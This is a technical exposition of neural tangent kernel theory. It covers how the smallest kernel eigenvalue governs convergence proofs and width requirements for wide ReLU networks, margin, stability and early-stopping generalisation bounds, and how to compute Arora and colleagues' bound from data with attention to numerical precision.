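A lower bound on λ_min for random weights describes the network before training. Training moves the weights, which switches neurons on and off and changes the kernel matrix. A convergence proof therefore has to show that the smallest eigenvalue does not fall close to zero during training. Du and colleagues proved this for the two-layer ReLU network, and most later proofs follow the outline of their argument or replace one part of it. Below, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, and K(t) is the kernel matrix of the actual network at time t.

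### From an eigenvalue to a rate of decay

Take gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The loss Φ = ½‖u − y‖² then falls at a speed equal to the squared length of its gradient, which is at least 2λ_min(K(t))Φ. Hence

dΦ/dt ≤ −2 λ_min(K(t)) Φ.

A quantity that always loses at least a fixed fraction of itself per unit of time decays exponentially. If λ_min(K(t)) never drops below λ_min/2, then

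Φ(t) ≤ exp(−λ_min t) Φ(0).

Each training step of finite size η multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ_min/2, provided that η is at most of order λ_min/n².

### Closing the loop

Assume for the moment that λ_min(K) has stayed above λ_min/2 up to time t. The gradient with respect to one neuron's weights has length at most √(n/m) ‖u − y‖. Since ‖u − y‖ decays exponentially, the total distance that any one neuron can travel is finite, however long training lasts:

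‖wᵣ(t) − wᵣ(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ_min).

The factor 1/√m appears because all the neurons contribute to each prediction, so each one has to move less when the network is wider.

Suppose that no neuron has moved further than some distance R. Neuron r can then have switched on or off for input xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ| was at most R at the start. This starting value is a normal random number with standard deviation κ, so the chance is at most about 0.8R/κ. An entry of K changes only through neurons that switch on one of its two inputs, so on average it changes by at most 1.6R/κ. Du and colleagues add up this change over all n² entries. With probability at least 1 − δ (δ here is a failure probability, not the separation between inputs), this gives

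‖K(t) − K(0)‖ ≤ 1.6 n²R/(κδ).

If R is a small enough multiple of κδλ_min/n², the smallest eigenvalue therefore falls by less than λ_min/4. A width of only about n²/λ_min² is enough for it to start at ¾λ_min or more, so it stays above λ_min/2.

The argument has now arrived at its own assumption, but it isn't circular. Suppose that the eigenvalue does fall to λ_min/2, and consider the first moment when this happens. Until then the loss decayed fast, so every neuron stayed within R of its start, so the eigenvalue is still above λ_min/2, which is a contradiction. All that the proof needs is for the cap on each neuron's movement to be smaller than R. Since ‖y − u(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ, solving for the width gives

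m of order n⁶ / (λ_min⁴ κ² δ³).

At this width, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero at the geometric rate above for any bounded labels. Du and colleagues proved the theorem for κ = 1, and Arora and colleagues added the factor κ².

### How wide the theorem needs the network to be

For n = 10,000, λ_min = 0.01, κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 10³⁹ neurons, ignoring constants. The networks in Arora and colleagues' experiments had 10⁴. The theorem also requires a learning rate of order 10⁻¹⁰, at which it guarantees a hundredfold drop in the loss only after about 10¹³ steps.

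Much of this comes from loose bounds in the proof. At the experiments' width, the bound on how far each neuron moves is about 20,000, while the MNIST weight vectors start with a length of about 0.3. Adding up the changes in all n² entries of K gives as loose a bound here as it did when comparing K with H∞ at initialisation.

Working with the Jacobian J directly reduces the width required. The smallest singular value of J can't fall by more than the norm of the change in J, and Arora and colleagues prove that the square of this norm is at most of order n²/(√m λ_min κ δ^1.5). In continuous time, keeping this bound below a small multiple of λ_min completes the argument and requires a width of order n⁴/(λ_min⁴ κ² δ³). In the example this is 10³¹ neurons, a hundred million times fewer than before but still impractical. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and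 Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) uses this approach for networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. The gradients of these networks change smoothly with the weights, and the width condition contains 1/λ_min³ instead of 1/λ_min⁴.

No proof could remove the width requirement entirely, however. To move a prediction from 0 to 1, the roughly m/2 neurons active on that input must each change their value of w·x by 2/√m on average. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.02, twice κ. Half of the active neurons have an output sign aᵣ opposite to the label, so gradient descent pushes their values down towards zero, and a change of 0.02 is enough to switch most of them off. For few neurons to switch, m must be well above 4/κ², which is 40,000 here. A larger κ would lower this threshold, but it would also increase the network's random initial outputs, which training then has to cancel.

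Du and colleagues tested the loop on artificial data, with 1,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and labels drawn from a normal distribution. They trained networks of several widths for 100 steps. Wider networks fitted the data faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. This is an easy test because nearly perpendicular inputs like these give a λ_min of about ¼.

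### A separate rate for each eigenvector

In the linear recursion, the error along eigenvector vᵢ of H∞ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ per step. Arora and colleagues' finer theorem, which takes the labels into account, proves that the resulting formula gives the real network's ‖y − uₖ‖ to within ε at every step k.

The proof treats the real network as the linear recursion plus a small disturbance at each step, which comes from the neurons that switch and from the difference between K and H∞. Each disturbance is proportional to the current error. The earlier theorem guarantees that this error decays, so the disturbances add up to a total of order n^3.5/(√m λ_min² κ δ²). The initial outputs add another term of order √n κ/δ.

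So the required width still depends on λ_min, even though the training speed for typical labels no longer does. The theorem requires κ of order εδ/√n and m of order n⁷/(λ_min⁴ κ² δ⁴ ε²). For 10,000 labels of ±1, the vector y has length 100, so an accuracy of 1% means ε = 1. With λ_min and δ as before, κ must be about 0.001 and m about 10⁴⁶.

Arora and colleagues used the same basic set-up in all their experiments. They took 10,000 training and 2,000 validation images from the first two classes of each of MNIST and CIFAR. They labelled one class +1 and the other −1, and rescaled every image to length 1. The network had 10,000 neurons, and κ was 0.01. They trained only the first layer, using gradient descent on all examples at once with a learning rate of 0.001, until the squared loss converged. When testing their generalisation bound, they also replaced a chosen share of the training and test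 labels with random signs.

At this learning rate, the formula predicts that reducing the error along an eigenvector a hundredfold takes 44 steps if the eigenvalue is 100, about 4,600 if it is 1, and about 460,000 if it is 0.01.

The training-speed experiment compared true labels, random labels, and worst-case labels that lie along the eigenvector of H∞ with the smallest eigenvalue. On both datasets the network fitted the true labels fastest, fitted the random labels more slowly, and made extremely slow progress on the worst-case labels. Arora and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of H∞ and found that they fall off quickly. The true labels project mainly on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while the random labels project almost uniformly across all the eigenvectors.

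The test with worst-case labels is the most informative, because it is unlikely to have been tried without the theory. The evidence is qualitative, though. It confirms the order of the three training speeds at a width far below what the theorem covers, but does not show how closely the loss follows the formula.

### Convergence without the smallest eigenvalue

Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, object that a convergence rate based on λ_min goes to zero as the dataset grows. They average the loss over the examples, which replaces H∞ by H∞/n. The largest eigenvalue of H∞/n tends to a positive constant, so the learning rate must stay bounded. Since λ_min(H∞) is at most ½, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞/n is at most 1/(2n). The bound on the number of training steps therefore grows at least in proportion to n, even for data with the largest possible λ_min.

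As n grows, the eigenvalues of H∞/n approach those of an integral operator that depends only on the distribution of the inputs. The operator maps a function f to a new function whose value at x is the average, over random inputs s, of f(s) times the kernel value at x and s. Su and Yang assume that the labels come from a target function without noise, and split the target into the operator's eigenfunctions. If the first few eigenfunctions capture the whole target, the smallest of their eigenvalues sets the convergence rate and doesn't change with n. A width of order n log n times the inverse fourth power of that eigenvalue is then enough.

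In return, the training error only falls to a residual of order 1/√n, and training has to stop after about log n steps. The constants are also large, and the residual depends on the gap between the last eigenvalue in use and the next one. Even with a generous gap of 0.1, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with 90% confidence takes about 20 million examples.

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, and a polynomial target of degree ℓ is a combination of those up to degree ℓ. Su and Yang trained a network with 2,000 neurons on 1,000 such inputs and found that it learned linear targets faster than quadratic ones, and both more slowly in higher dimensions. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) also uses the alignment between labels and kernel to tighten the convergence rate based on λ_min.

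Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replace the squared loss with the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which keeps falling as the prediction grows in the right direction. Classification only requires each prediction to have the correct sign, while driving the squared loss to zero requires fitting every label exactly, and therefore moving along every eigenvector of K, including the one with the smallest eigenvalue.

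In their proof a margin γ replaces λ_min. Let v be a rule that assigns to every possible starting weight vector w a direction of movement v(w), of length at most 1. The data have margin γ if some such rule satisfies

yᵢ E[ v(w)·xᵢ 1[w·xᵢ > 0] ] ≥ γ for every training example i,

so that a single movement pushes all the predictions the right way at once. The margin can't exceed ½, because each neuron is inactive on a given input half of the time. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Random labels can push it down to about 1/√n, while on an artificial problem whose label depends on two of the input coordinates it shrinks only like 1/ln n.

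The proof uses a reference point, the starting weights plus a multiple of the good movement, at which the loss is tiny. Every step of gradient descent brings the weights closer to this point unless the loss is already low. The weights therefore stay near their starting values, and the proof does not involve inverting K.

The required width grows only with the logarithm of n, but it contains a factor of 1/γ⁸. The constants are explicit. For 10,000 examples, an average training loss of 0.1 and 90% confidence, the theorem needs about 5.3 million/γ⁸ neurons. That is 1.4 billion at the largest possible margin, γ = ½, and 5 × 10²² at γ = 0.01, the scale for random labels. Increasing the number of examples to a million raises the required width by only about 20% if γ stays the same. The guarantee extends to test error, with constants that are just as large. Even with γ = ½, the main term of the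 bound on misclassification falls to 0.1 only with about 50 million examples.

Changing the algorithm can also remove λ_min from the convergence rate. The Gauss–Newton method multiplies the vector of errors by K⁻¹ before each step, so in the linearised model the error shrinks by the same factor along every eigenvector. Each step requires solving a linear system with n unknowns. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) credits Cayci with a 2025 proof that the method's convergence rate does not depend on how well conditioned the kernel is. However, if the outputs start at zero, the linearised model's parameters still move by JᵀK⁻¹y, so faster training doesn't shorten the distance they travel, √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

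### Convergence without staying close

All of these width conditions keep the weights near their initial values. This is harder for deep networks because the kernel becomes highly variable. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* cites a result of Hanin and Nica that the kernel's variance grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width.

In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues proved convergence for deep networks without confining the weights. Their proof covers networks with smooth, bounded activations, trained by continuous-time gradient descent with added random noise and weight decay. The inverse temperature β sets the noise level, and a larger β means less noise. They choose the weight decay so that the weights would keep their initial distribution if there were no data.

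The main tool, inspired by the second law of thermodynamics, limits how much more likely any event can become during training than it was at initialisation. If the initial loss is moderate, an event with initial probability q has probability at most about q^(1/β) at any later time, up to constant factors. The event to rule out is that the smallest eigenvalue of K is too low. Ignoring logarithms, this has probability about exp(−m/n) at initialisation, so its probability during training is at most about exp(−m/(βn)), which is small if m is well above βn.

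This is why the 1/m failure probability in Banerjee and colleagues' bound was too large for them. With a trillion neurons and β = 10,000, it would grow to 0.997.

The theorem still depends on the smallest eigenvalue, since λ₁, the first-layer eigenvalue from Banerjee and colleagues' bound, appears in both the rate and the width. The noise also prevents the loss from reaching zero. With the scaling that practitioners normally use, the loss settles at a floor of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that switching off the noise at a suitable time lets the loss go to zero. The probability of this tends to 1 as n grows if the input dimension is well below √n.

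In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the Jacobian's direction changed substantially during noisy training. The loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β, and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of feature inner products stayed away from zero.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) also allows the weights to move far from their starting values, and requires only one wide block near the output. But it proves only that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be a global minimum.

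Among the earlier results that Tsipory and colleagues survey, the smallest width required for plain gradient descent on the squared loss is about n^(5/3)/d for networks with one hidden layer, and n² in a single wide layer for deep networks. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random part of the data at each step, and two proofs for deep networks trained this way require widths of n¹⁷ and n²⁴. The table compares the results described above, omitting constants and keeping eigenvalues, margins and the target loss fixed.

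| Result | Quantity that sets the rate | Width | Growth in width when n rises tenfold | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | λ_min | n⁶/λ_min⁴ | 1,000,000 times | zero |
| Su and Yang | an eigenvalue fixed by the target function | n log n | about 12 times | falls to a residual that shrinks with n |
| Ji and Telgarsky | margin γ | (log n)/γ⁸ | about 1.1 times | any chosen level above zero |
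| Tsipory and colleagues, one hidden layer | λ₁ | n² | 100 times | floor set by the noise |
| Tsipory and colleagues, deeper | λ₁ | n³ | 1,000 times | floor set by the noise |

Tsipory and colleagues also argue that β must grow at least in proportion to n. For the same kind of noisy training, Harel and colleagues had proved that the gap between test and training loss is at most about √(βL₀/(2n)), where L₀ is the initial loss. If β grew more slowly than n, this gap would vanish for large n. A network that reached a low training loss on random labels would then also predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible. So no theorem can guarantee both a low training loss and a small gap for every set of labels.

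## From distance travelled to a bound on test error

Convergence proofs also hold for random labels, so convergence alone doesn't show that a network will do well on new examples. Arora and colleagues bound the test error using the distance the weights move during training. If gradient descent fits the data without moving the weights far, the trained network belongs to a small class of networks close to the starting point, and that class has low Rademacher complexity.

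### How far the weights travel

In the linearised model with zero initial outputs, a full run of training moves the weights by √(yᵀK⁻¹y). Cutting off the sum over steps at step k gives

squared distance after k steps = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ]² (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ.

Each bracket starts at 0 and rises towards 1, so the distance grows towards its final value and never exceeds it. The last part of the distance comes from directions with small eigenvalues. In the example of two inputs 0.1 radian apart with labels (1, −1), ten steps at a learning rate of 1 move the weights by 1.8 out of an eventual 10.4, and 83% of the error remains.

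The disturbances that separate the real network's loss from the linear formula also affect the distance. Arora and colleagues bound their effect and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total distance at every step is at most

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) + O(nκ/(λ_min δ)) + P/(m^¼ κ^½),

where P is a polynomial in n, 1/λ_min and 1/δ. The last term vanishes as the width m grows. The middle term does not, because it pays for cancelling the random initial outputs, whose size depends on κ and not on m.

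The middle term is a very loose estimate. With n = 10,000, λ_min = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and the experiments' κ = 0.01, it is about 100,000 before constants, while the main term is at most √(n/λ_min) = 1,000. In fact, each initial output has a standard deviation of κ/√2, so the vector of all 10,000 has length about 0.7. In the linearised model, cancelling these outputs moves the weights by at most 0.7/√0.01, or about 7. The theorem has to use the provable bound, so it requires a much smaller κ.

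### How flexible the reachable networks are

Consider all networks whose weights lie within a total distance B of the starting weights, and suppose for the moment that no neuron switches on any training input. The outputs are then linear in the weights. The starting weights contribute a fixed amount that averages to zero over the random signs ε, which leaves the largest inner product between Jᵀε and a vector of length B. Hence

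R(F) ≤ (B/n) E‖Jᵀε‖ ≤ (B/n) √(trace K) ≈ (B/n) √(n/2) = B/√(2n).

The second inequality holds because the cross terms in ‖Jᵀε‖² average to zero, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries of K, each about ½. That sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a few tiny ones do not affect this step.

Neurons do switch, and this is why the proof also has to limit how far each one moves. Let R be the largest distance that any single neuron travels. As in the convergence proof, at most a share of about 0.8R/κ of the neurons can then switch on a given input. Each of them can push the output away from the linear formula by at most 2R/√m. Together they add about

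1.6 R²√m/κ + R√(2 ln(2/δ))

to the Rademacher complexity. If the only limit were the total distance B, a single neuron could have moved by B, so R could be as large as B and the first term would grow with the width. Gradient descent spreads the movement over all the neurons, however. The convergence proof gives R of order n/(√m λ_min √δ), and with this value both terms shrink like 1/√m.

### The theorem and the places where λ_min enters

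The Rademacher bound applies to a class chosen before the data arrive, but B depends on the training labels. Arora and colleagues therefore use a series of classes of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ_min), since B can be no larger than this for labels between −1 and 1. They apply the bound to all the classes at once, then use the class whose radius is B rounded up to the next integer. Rounding adds at most 1 to B. Dividing the failure probability among the classes puts λ_min inside a logarithm in the bound.

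After enough steps the training error is at most 1/√n. Adding twice the Rademacher complexity and the sampling term gives Theorem 5.1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the random initialisation,

test error ≤ √( 2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n ) + O( √( log(n/(λ_min δ)) / n ) ).

The error here can be any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for an exact prediction and changes by no more than the prediction does. For labels of ±1, one such loss is the ramp loss, which equals 1 when the sign is wrong and falls linearly to 0 as the prediction approaches the label. The ramp loss is never below the classification error, so the same bound holds for the share of wrong answers. The network's width does not appear in the bound.

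Tracking the constants through the proof gives a remainder of about 0.12 for n = 10,000, λ_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The training error and the various allowances contribute 0.05, and sampling contributes 0.07. Lowering λ_min to 0.000001 would raise the remainder to about 0.13.

The theorem's conditions depend on λ_min far more strongly than the remainder does. The table uses the same n, λ_min and δ, omits unspecified constants, and takes the width from the largest correction term in the proof.

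| Place where λ_min enters | Requirement or effect | Value | If λ_min halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-degeneracy of the data | λ_min(H∞) is at least the assumed value with probability 1 − δ/3 | 0.01 | weaker assumption |
| Initialisation scale | κ at most λ_min δ/n | 10⁻⁷ | halves |
| Width | m at least n¹⁰/(λ_min⁸ δ⁶) | 10⁶² | 256 times larger |
| Learning rate | η at most λ_min/n² | 10⁻¹⁰ | halves |
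| Number of steps | at least log(n/δ)/(η λ_min) | 10¹³ | 4 times larger |
| Remainder of the bound | logarithm of 1/λ_min | 0.12 | rises by about 0.001 |

The main term also contains λ_min, but only as one of n eigenvalues, each weighted by the labels. Suppose there are 10,000 labels of ±1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01. If the labels have a squared projection of 1 on its eigenvector, which is the average over all eigenvectors, this direction adds 100 to the quadratic form and would by itself make the main term 0.14. If the squared projection is 0.01, it adds 1 and would by itself make the main term 0.014.

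### Why λ_min alone cannot give a useful bound

For labels of ±1, replacing every eigenvalue of H∞ with the smallest turns the quadratic form into n/λ_min and the complexity measure into √(2/λ_min). This estimate is at least 2 because λ_min is at most ½. The loss never exceeds 1, so the estimate is vacuous for every dataset, whatever its size. In the best-conditioned case, where the inputs are all perpendicular, H∞ is half the identity matrix, λ_min reaches its maximum of ½, and the complexity measure equals 2 for every assignment of ±1 labels.

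Changing the kernel or its scale does not help. For a general kernel matrix K, the same Rademacher argument gives a main term of

(2/n) √( trace K × yᵀK⁻¹y ).

The trace is at least nλ_min, and the crude estimate of the quadratic form is n/λ_min, so λ_min cancels in their product and the result is again at least 2. Smaller labels don't help either, because labels of ±0.1 make the weights travel a tenth as far, but a loss that separates right from wrong answers at that scale has to be ten times steeper.

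The failure is unavoidable because an estimate based on λ_min alone must also hold for random labels. The average of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y over random ±1 labels is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. Since the eigenvalues add up to n/2, that sum is at least 2n, so the root-mean-square value of the complexity measure is at least 2 whatever the inputs are. For the measure to fall below 1, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y must be below n/2, which is at most a quarter of its average for random labels. Only labels weighted towards the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues can achieve this.

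### The smallest function that fits the data

The quadratic form also has a meaning that does not involve the weights. Each kernel k has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains every sum g(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ k(x, xⱼ), with squared norm cᵀKc, and the limits of such sums. The inner product of any function g in this space with k(·, x) equals g(x).

If such a sum g over the training inputs fits the labels, its coefficients satisfy Kc = y, so c = K⁻¹y and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. Any other function in the space that fits the labels is g + h, where h is zero at every training input. The inner product of h with each k(·, xⱼ) is h(xⱼ) = 0, so h is perpendicular to g and adding it can only increase the norm. Therefore g is the smallest-norm function that fits the labels. For the linearised network, the norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight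 change that produces it, so the shortest weight change that fits the labels produces g.

If the labels come from a fixed function of norm M, the quadratic form is at most M² for any number of examples, because that function is itself one of the candidates. The main term is then at most M√(2/n), so it goes to zero as n grows, even if λ_min does too.

Arora and colleagues use this to list functions that the network provably learns. The simplest are linear functions, with labels yᵢ = β·xᵢ. The power series of H∞ begins with a quarter of the matrix of inner products of the inputs, and the remaining terms have no negative eigenvalues. This gives yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y ≤ 4‖β‖², which does not depend on λ_min, so nearly identical inputs do not loosen it. With ‖β‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the main term is at most 0.028, well below the remainder of 0.12.

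More generally, for labels α(β·x)ᵖ with p equal to 1 or any even number, √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ. The bound for a sum of such functions is the sum of their bounds, so the result also covers functions like cos(β·x) − 1. It excludes cubes and higher odd powers because the power series of H∞ has no such terms.

### Deep networks and stochastic gradient descent

Cao and Gu (2019) reach a similar bound by a different method in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*. They train all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss ℓ, using a single pass of stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step. The final predictor is the network at a randomly chosen step.

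The weights at step i depend only on examples 1 to i − 1, so example i is a fair test of them before it becomes a training example. The average loss along the run therefore estimates the test loss of the randomly chosen network. Near its starting weights a wide network is almost linear, which makes the loss almost convex. A standard argument from online learning then limits how much worse the run does in total than any fixed setting of the weights nearby. With probability at least 1 − δ over the initialisation, the expected share of wrong answers is at most

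min over f of (4/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + O( LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n) ),

where f ranges over the linearised networks within a distance of order R from the start, in units comparable with B. A larger R lowers the first term and raises the second. The bound requires neither interpolation nor an invertible kernel matrix, although the width must be of order n⁷.

The kernel matrix comes in when Cao and Gu choose R. They look for the shortest weight change that gives every example a prediction of the right sign and of sufficient size. Up to logarithms and constants, the bound becomes

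L · min over ỹ of √( ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ / n ),

where Θ is the infinite-width kernel matrix with all layers trained, and ỹ ranges over targets with the same signs as the labels and a size of at least 1. Classification needs only the right sign, so a target may exceed 1 wherever this shortens the journey. λ_min now affects only the width.

Cao and Gu describe their bound as sharper than that of Arora and colleagues. For two layers, Θ equals H∞ plus a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so Cao and Gu's quadratic form is no larger. But their proof also multiplies the targets by a factor of about ½ ln n plus an allowance for the initial outputs, to make the logistic loss small. For n = 10,000, ½ ln n is 4.6, and an unspecified constant multiplies everything. The main term of Arora and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 has an explicit constant of √2, so it can be the smaller of the two on a real dataset.

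### Bounds based on a margin

The minimum over targets in Cao and Gu's bound is a margin in another form. Take a direction of length 1 in weight space, and let γ be the smallest amount by which a unit step in that direction moves any training prediction towards its correct sign, to first order. For the direction that makes γ largest, and an invertible kernel matrix K,

1/γ² = min over ỹ of ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ ≤ yᵀK⁻¹y.

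With two inputs 0.1 radian apart, the margin is 0.70 for labels (1, 1) and 0.096 for labels (1, −1). These margins are the reciprocals of the distances 1.43 and 10.4 from the earlier table.

A margin can exist when K is not invertible, so a positive margin is a weaker assumption than a positive λ_min. In the noisy 2-XOR problem, for example, inputs have d coordinates and are scaled to length 1. The label depends on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero, and every other coordinate is a random sign. For d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, and the negative of each is also a possible input with the same label. If a sample contains a repeated input or more than six opposite pairs, λ_min(H∞) is zero and Theorem 5.1 does not apply, but the margin is still at least of order 1/d.

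Ji and Telgarsky turned a margin into a bound on test error for networks with one hidden layer. Their argument resembles that of Arora and colleagues, with a limit on how far the weights move followed by a Rademacher bound. The limit on the distance is of order 1/γ², up to logarithms, so the bound is of order 1/(γ²√n). (They define the margin by capping each neuron's movement separately, so their γ is never the larger of the two.)

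In 2025, Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, improved the dependence on n and extended the result to deep networks. They prove that the weights stay within a distance of order 1/γ of the start, so the Rademacher complexity is of order 1/(γ√n), times a factor that depends on depth. They then use a sharper inequality for smooth losses, due to Srebro and colleagues. Up to logarithms, the gap between test and training loss is at most of order

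√(training loss) × R(F) + R(F)² + 1/n.

When the training loss is close to zero, the first term disappears and the gap is of order R(F)², which falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Their final bound on the test loss, averaged over the training run, is of order L⁶/(γ²n). Up to factors of L, this is the square of Cao and Gu's L/(γ√n), so it is much smaller when n is much larger than 1/γ². Ji and Telgarsky had already noted that a smoothness argument gives the faster rate for one hidden layer, with large constants.

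The bound still grows quickly with depth. With five hidden layers, L⁶ is 15,625, so the bound cannot drop below 1 until n exceeds 15,625/γ², even ignoring the logarithms. But an earlier bound for deep ReLU networks by Chen and colleagues (2021) grew exponentially with depth. It also grew like the square root of the width, which makes it useless for very wide networks.

Li and colleagues tested the rate on 2-XOR data with two-layer networks of 128 neurons. The margin for this data is of order 1/d, so the theory predicts an error proportional to d²/n, and they measured about 0.15 d²/n. The agreement is encouraging but is little evidence for the theorem itself, which requires a width of order 1/γ⁸. For d = 6, that is more than a million neurons, even ignoring the other factors. There are also only 64 possible inputs when d = 6, so a sample of 64 contains about 63% of them on average, and much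 of the test set is also training data.

### Bounds based on stability and early stopping

A stability argument compares the results of training the network on two datasets that differ in a single example, and it doesn't use a class of functions. If replacing any one example hardly changes the predictions, the network's test error must be close to its training error.

For a smooth convex loss, a small enough gradient step on the same data never pushes two runs apart. If their training sets differ in one example, only that example can separate them, and it has weight 1/n in each step. For the logistic loss and a two-layer network, the norm of its gradient is at most its loss. The total separation, averaged over the choice of example, is therefore at most of order 1/n times the learning rate times the sum of the training losses over the run. With margin γ, the learning rate times this sum stays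 of order 1/γ² up to logarithms, however long training lasts, so the generalisation gap is of order 1/(γ²n). This answers the objection by Arora and colleagues that older stability bounds become vacuous after many passes over the data.

A neural network's loss is not convex, but Li and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2020) with showing that, for smooth activations, its curvature differs from a linear model's by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024) used this approach for networks with one hidden layer. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) extended it to deep networks. Their bound has a factor that grows exponentially with depth and needs a width of order 1/γ^(6L+4). The approach relies on second derivatives, so it does not cover the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. The table compares these bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

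| Result | Network | Bound on test error | Role of λ_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n) | conditions and remainder |
| Cao and Gu | L layers, ReLU | L/(γ√n) | width only |
| Ji and Telgarsky | one hidden layer, ReLU | 1/(γ²√n) | none |
| Taheri and colleagues | L hidden layers, smooth | exp(O(L))/(γ²n) | none |
| Li and colleagues | L hidden layers, ReLU | L⁶/(γ²n) | none |

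For regression, early stopping plays a role similar to that of margins in classification. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for deep networks with smooth activations. It proves that the trained network stays close to the function produced by gradient descent in the function space of the infinite-width kernel. After T steps, the average squared difference between the two is at most of order (ηT)⁴/m, times the input dimension and a factor exponential in depth. Known guarantees for kernel methods then carry over to the network.

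Their rate depends on two numbers, β and s. The first measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and β ≥ ½ means the target lies in the kernel's function space. The second, which lies between 0 and 1, describes the whole spectrum by limiting how fast the number of eigenvalues above a threshold grows as the threshold falls, and s = 1 is always allowed. If 2β + s > 1, the squared error beyond the unavoidable part falls like n^(−2β/(2β+s)), up to logarithms, and no method can improve on this rate in general. For β = ½ the error falls like n^(−1/2) with s = 1 and like n^(−2/3) with s = ½.

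The smallest eigenvalue does not appear because training stops long before it could matter. For β = ½ and s = 1, the number of steps is of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 examples. The loss is an average over the examples, so with a learning rate of 1 the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of about exp(−λ/100). For an eigenvalue of 0.01, 99.99% of the error remains. The network barely fits that part of the labels, so its weights never move the long distance that fitting it would require.

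## Computing the bound from data

Computing the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound, √(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n), takes five steps and no training.

1. Scale every input to length 1. For images this discards differences in overall brightness.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair of inputs, and from it the entry of H∞.
3. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ of H∞.
4. Project the labels on each eigenvector and square the result.
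5. Divide each squared projection by its eigenvalue, add up the quotients, multiply by 2/n and take the square root.

With 10,000 examples, the matrix has 100 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number, so a laptop is enough. The rest of the bound adds about 0.12 at this sample size.

The eigenvectors show where the total comes from, but there is a cheaper way to get the total alone. Add the examples one at a time. When example n arrives, the quadratic form rises by

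(yₙ − g(xₙ))² / dₙ,

where g is the smallest-norm function that fits the earlier labels, and dₙ is the determinant of the new kernel matrix divided by that of the old one. A small dₙ means that the earlier inputs already determine the prediction at xₙ almost completely. In the example of two inputs 0.1 radian apart, the first label contributes 2. The earlier label predicts 0.96 for the second input, and dₙ is 0.036, so a second label of 1 adds 0.04 and a second label of −1 adds 107. A Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose, produces all these increments in about n³/3 operations. One run therefore gives the bound for every smaller dataset along the way, and picks out the examples that raise it most.

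### Near-duplicates and rounding

An exact copy of an input makes H∞ singular. If the copy has the same label, dropping it does not change the quadratic form. If it has a different label, no function fits both, and the quadratic form is infinite.

Near-copies are harder to deal with. For 10,000 examples, the main term reaches 1 when the quadratic form reaches 5,000. Two inputs 0.0025 radian apart with opposite labels are enough to raise the form to that value, since the smaller eigenvalue of their kernel matrix is 0.0004. This holds whatever the other 9,998 examples are, because adding examples never lowers the form.

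Single precision (32 bits per number) can't resolve an eigenvalue that small in a matrix of this size. The eigenvalues of H∞ add up to n/2 = 5,000, and when the inputs all point in similar directions, as images with non-negative pixels tend to, the largest eigenvalue makes up much of that sum. Standard routines can make errors of about 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue, so if it is near 5,000, computed eigenvalues below about 0.0006 are noise. Double precision (64 bits) lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹².

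The problem gets worse with more data because the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n while the smallest shrinks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that for some kernels single precision fails at around 10,000 examples.

The formula for H∞ is unreliable in single precision when two inputs are nearly parallel. Numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and the cosine of an angle comes that close to 1 at 0.00035 radian. For smaller angles, the computed angle is zero, or it is undefined because the rounded inner product exceeds 1. Computing the angle as 2 arcsin(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖/2) avoids both problems.

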